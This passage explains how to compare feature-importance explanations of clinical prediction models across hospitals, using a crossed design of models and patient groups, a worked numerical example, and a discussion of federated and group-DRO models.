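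They also developed a score that measures how differently the most important variables are distributed at two sites, with a heavy penalty for missing ones. With the top 13 variables, the score correlated at 0.95 with the fall in AUC. There were only five new sites, but 16 of 18 further tests with other starting sites and models gave correlations above 0.9. The score doesn't use outcomes, so it can't measure a Y|X-shift directly.

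### Crossing models with patients

To separate these causes, researchers can explain every model on every site's patients, using the same reference data throughout. Suppose site A's model has the earlier coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8, and site B's has 0.35 and 0.8. The table shows the typical contributions of the first and second features.

| Model | Site A's patients | Site B's patients |
|---|---|---|
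| Trained at site A | 0.50, 0.80 | 1.00, 0.80 |
| Trained at site B | 0.35, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.80 |

For either group of patients, the first feature's score is 30% lower with site B's model than with site A's. But if each hospital explained only its own model on its own patients, the score would be 0.50 at site A and 0.70 at site B, because the feature's values vary twice as much among site B's patients. An analyst comparing those two scores would wrongly conclude that site B's model relies more on the feature.

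With $I(M,S)$ as a feature's score for the model from site $M$ on patients from site $S$, the average effect of changing the model is

$$\tfrac12\big[I(B,A)-I(A,A)+I(B,B)-I(A,B)\big]$$

This is −0.225 for the first feature. The average effect of changing the patients, calculated the same way, is +0.425, and the two add up to the observed difference of +0.20. The averages can hide an important interaction if a model uses a feature only for patients who are common at one site, so the analyst should also report all four scores.

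Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*. They used three algorithms to train shared models through federated learning, which trains a model across hospitals without moving patient records, and explained each model at four hospitals. The main predictors within a hospital were much the same for all three algorithms, but the order of secondary features, such as medications and laboratory values, differed between hospitals.

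The hospitals shared the models, so these differences must come from the patients, the records, the reference data or chance. Chance may explain much of the difference, because the smallest hospital had only about 100 validation patients. The agreement between algorithms is unsurprising, since their AUCs for delirium differed by only 0.001.

To study robust training, an analyst would train an ERM model and a group DRO model at each site, then compare each site's two models on the same patients. If group DRO lowers the ward code's score for both sites' patients, differences between the patients can't explain the drop. Each combination of site and training objective still needs several training runs.

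Hospitals may be able to do this by exchanging models instead of patient records. Default LIME needs only summary statistics from the reference data. SHAP usually needs individual reference cases, which could come from a public dataset with the same columns. The hospitals also have to agree on codes, units and how to treat missing values before they train any models.

A model may have to extrapolate for patients unlike those it was trained on. Weighting the explained patients toward the shared population of Liu and colleagues reduces this problem. If the two sites' models still differ on that population, the cause could be a Y|X-shift. But a model that is too simple can also have different coefficients when it is fitted to a different mix of patients. Retraining both models on data reweighted to the shared population would help distinguish these explanations.
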